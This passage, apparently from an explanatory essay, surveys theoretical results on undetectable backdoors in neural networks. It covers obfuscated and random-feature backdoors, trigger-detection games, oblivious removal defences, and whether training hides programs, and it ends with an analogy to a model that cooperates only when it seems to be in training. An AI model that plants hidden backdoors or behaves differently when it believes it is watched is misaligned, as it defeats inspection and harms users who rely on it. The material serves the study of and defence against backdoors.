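| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Any network that its developer obfuscates after training | One-way functions and iO exist |
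| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing time | Deep networks with a random first layer and other restrictions | None |

The black-box theorem covers every classifier, but it doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights, who might notice the parts added for the backdoor. Random Fourier features, in the second row, are fixed random functions of the input, and training adjusts only what comes after them. To backdoor a model that uses these features, the dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

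Kalavasis and colleagues prove that an inspector can't tell an honest obfuscated network from a backdoored one, even if the inspector knows that both are obfuscated. They also prove that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. They extend the method to language models, using a technique for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, but call their constructions purely theoretical. A buyer such as a bank could also refuse to buy an obfuscated network.

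An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful to its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the random Fourier features construction, outsiders without the key can efficiently find better ways to fool the network than the backdoor.

### Weights that are almost the same with or without a backdoor

Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, from July 2026, concerns a different kind of backdoor. Its key lets the owner change any input into a different one that gives almost the same output. Someone could use this to pass off one input as another that it should not match.

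The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It reduces n inputs to a smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

For these networks, the probability distributions of honest and backdoored weights differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the difference is ε and an inspector sees one network that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the inspector's best guess is right with probability (1 + ε)/2, even with unlimited computing time. When ε is 1%, that probability is 50.5%. A simple test of the overall size of the weights does nearly as well as the best possible test.

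The theorem needs an assumption only to show that outsiders can't do what the key's owner can. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no outsider can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those the owner can find. The owner's advantage grows exponentially with n/m. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, also relies on lattice problems, and researchers scrutinised these assumptions extensively while developing its standards.

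The guarantee is weak for small networks. By the same rough formula, a difference of 1% requires 10,000 inputs for every output of the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which the formula gives a difference of about 57%. They leave exact figures for real network sizes to later work. The demonstration network was reasonable, since a simple classifier using its outputs sorted pictures of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with about 84% for purely linear models.

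The conditions also exclude most networks in use. Ordinary ReLU erases the differences between negative numbers, so the demonstration used a variant that only shrinks those differences. Even a final layer that narrows to ten categories breaks the second condition. Developers also normally train a language model's first layer instead of freezing it.

Honest networks in this class also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody knows where those pairs are. The backdoor therefore consists mostly of what the trainer knows, and the weights contain almost no trace of it. Even a perfect decompiler would return nearly the same kind of program for an honest network and a backdoored one, just as decompiling a binary can't reveal who else has a copy of its password.

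### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Inspectors have an easier task if they only have to recognise a triggered input when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, work done at ARC, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function and the range of inputs it normally receives.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
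3. The attacker replaces the function with one that gives a different answer on the trigger, but changes at most a share ε of normal inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can read the whole function. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who chose it could make the original and altered functions look interchangeable.

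With unlimited computing time, the result depends on how flexible the family of allowed functions is. Its VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For rules of the form "is x at least t?", d is 1, because no such rule can answer yes to 3 and no to 5. The defender's best chance of winning is about

1 − constant × d × ε

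or 1/2 if that is larger. Defence is therefore reliable when the attacker can change far fewer than one input in d. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspicious function's answers. These samples usually miss the changed inputs, so a majority vote of the new functions predicts what the original would have said.

This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that efficient defence is possible for any family of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. But if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, efficient defence is impossible for logic circuits in general, because an attacker can obfuscate the change.

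A defender can check a decision tree for a backdoor by running it once on an input and counting the yes-or-no questions it asks. Changing the answer for a very rare input requires a long path, since a random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular answer after 20 questions. Ordinary inputs seldom follow such a long path in a tree of limited size, so a high count suggests a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reached its answer.

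An example by Thomas Read shows that looking for unusual activity can miss a backdoor. A logic formula is altered so that its output changes on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. But the formula can be rewritten in an equivalent form in which one part is active almost only on the trigger. An interpretability researcher who recorded each neuron's typical activity could miss a backdoor for the same reason, and might find it only after describing the computation in units other than single neurons.

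### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without checking for germs. They adapt a 1980s technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 27 and 58, a user picks a random number, such as 91, and asks the program three questions:

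- 27 + 91 gives 18.
- 58 − 91 gives 67.
- 18 + 67 gives 85, the answer to the original question.

Each question has about a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 27 + 58 wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for models when the correct answers follow certain patterns. If the correct answers are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region, the user can query the model at random points on a line through the input of interest, then extrapolate from the model's answers to estimate the correct one. An attacker who planted a wrong answer at that input has little control over which points the user queries. The number of queries doesn't grow with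 the number of input variables, and the user needs no training data.

Extrapolating magnifies errors, though. In the basic version, with n variables, the model's error on most inputs must be at most about 1/(20n) of the error the user can accept in the final answer. With 100 variables, an answer accurate to within 1 requires a model that is accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs. Other versions cover polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. For these functions of yes-or-no inputs, the method can produce an entire clean model.

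The defence needs no access to the weights and no security assumption about the model, and the user can test the model's average accuracy. But it assumes that the correct answers have a simple pattern. Nobody has shown that the correct continuation of a sentence is close to a low-degree polynomial, so these guarantees don't cover language models.

Other precautions apply to training. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest that clients supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them. This would prevent backdoors planted only through those numbers, including the kind in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem. Fine-tuning is less dependable, because the 2022 paper shows that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

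### Whether ordinary training hides programs

The pessimistic argument's claim that some programs can't be understood from their code is true only in a limited sense. If the assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hold, no efficient reader can tell which of several equivalent programs an obfuscated one came from. The reader can still run it and may be able to describe what it does. Alex, for example, recognised that the Jane Street network computed MD5 but couldn't reverse the hash.

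Showing that networks can contain such programs is easier. If true is 1 and false is 0, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit, so a large enough network can contain an obfuscated one.

The claim about ordinary training has much less support. In every backdoor theorem, a person chooses secret values. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their iO-based construction. Gradient descent relies on gradual improvement, but one wrong step usually scrambles a cryptographic function's output completely, so a nearly correct version scores no better than a random one. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that small changes can destroy the security of most cryptographic systems, and that networks can't easily express the exact arithmetic these systems use.

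Their own result might seem to be a counterexample. They argue that "natural DNN instances inherently possess cryptographic properties", because engineers already use random compressing matrices to shorten data while roughly preserving distances. Such a layer can create a hard problem even if no one adds a cryptographic function.

But the hard problem is finding two inputs with nearly the same output, and a reader can understand the layer without solving it, because the layer multiplies its input by a known table of random numbers. Training didn't create the difficulty either, since it never changed those numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their findings extend to other compressing matrices, but they haven't shown this for trained ones.

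The result limits what reading weights can establish. A security team might want to confirm that no two different images in a certain set produce nearly identical outputs. Under the lattice assumption, some networks have such pairs, but no efficient method can find one, even if the person searching understands every layer.

Trained networks could still be obfuscated in an informal sense, which Christiano and colleagues consider much more plausible. Nobody tried to hide anything in ARC's 432-parameter network, but it has been hard to explain despite a lot of work. This difficulty isn't necessarily cryptographic. Researchers have explained several of the network's neurons and have completely decompiled other trained networks. But those networks were small and did simple tasks, so they are weak evidence that large language models contain nothing harder to read.

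Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. They point out that developers of such a model would have information a backdoor inspector lacks, including the training data and a record of the whole training process. Anyone with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger in their obfuscated circuits. Saved copies from training might similarly show when a hidden behaviour first appeared, but someone with only the final weights would have no earlier copies to compare.
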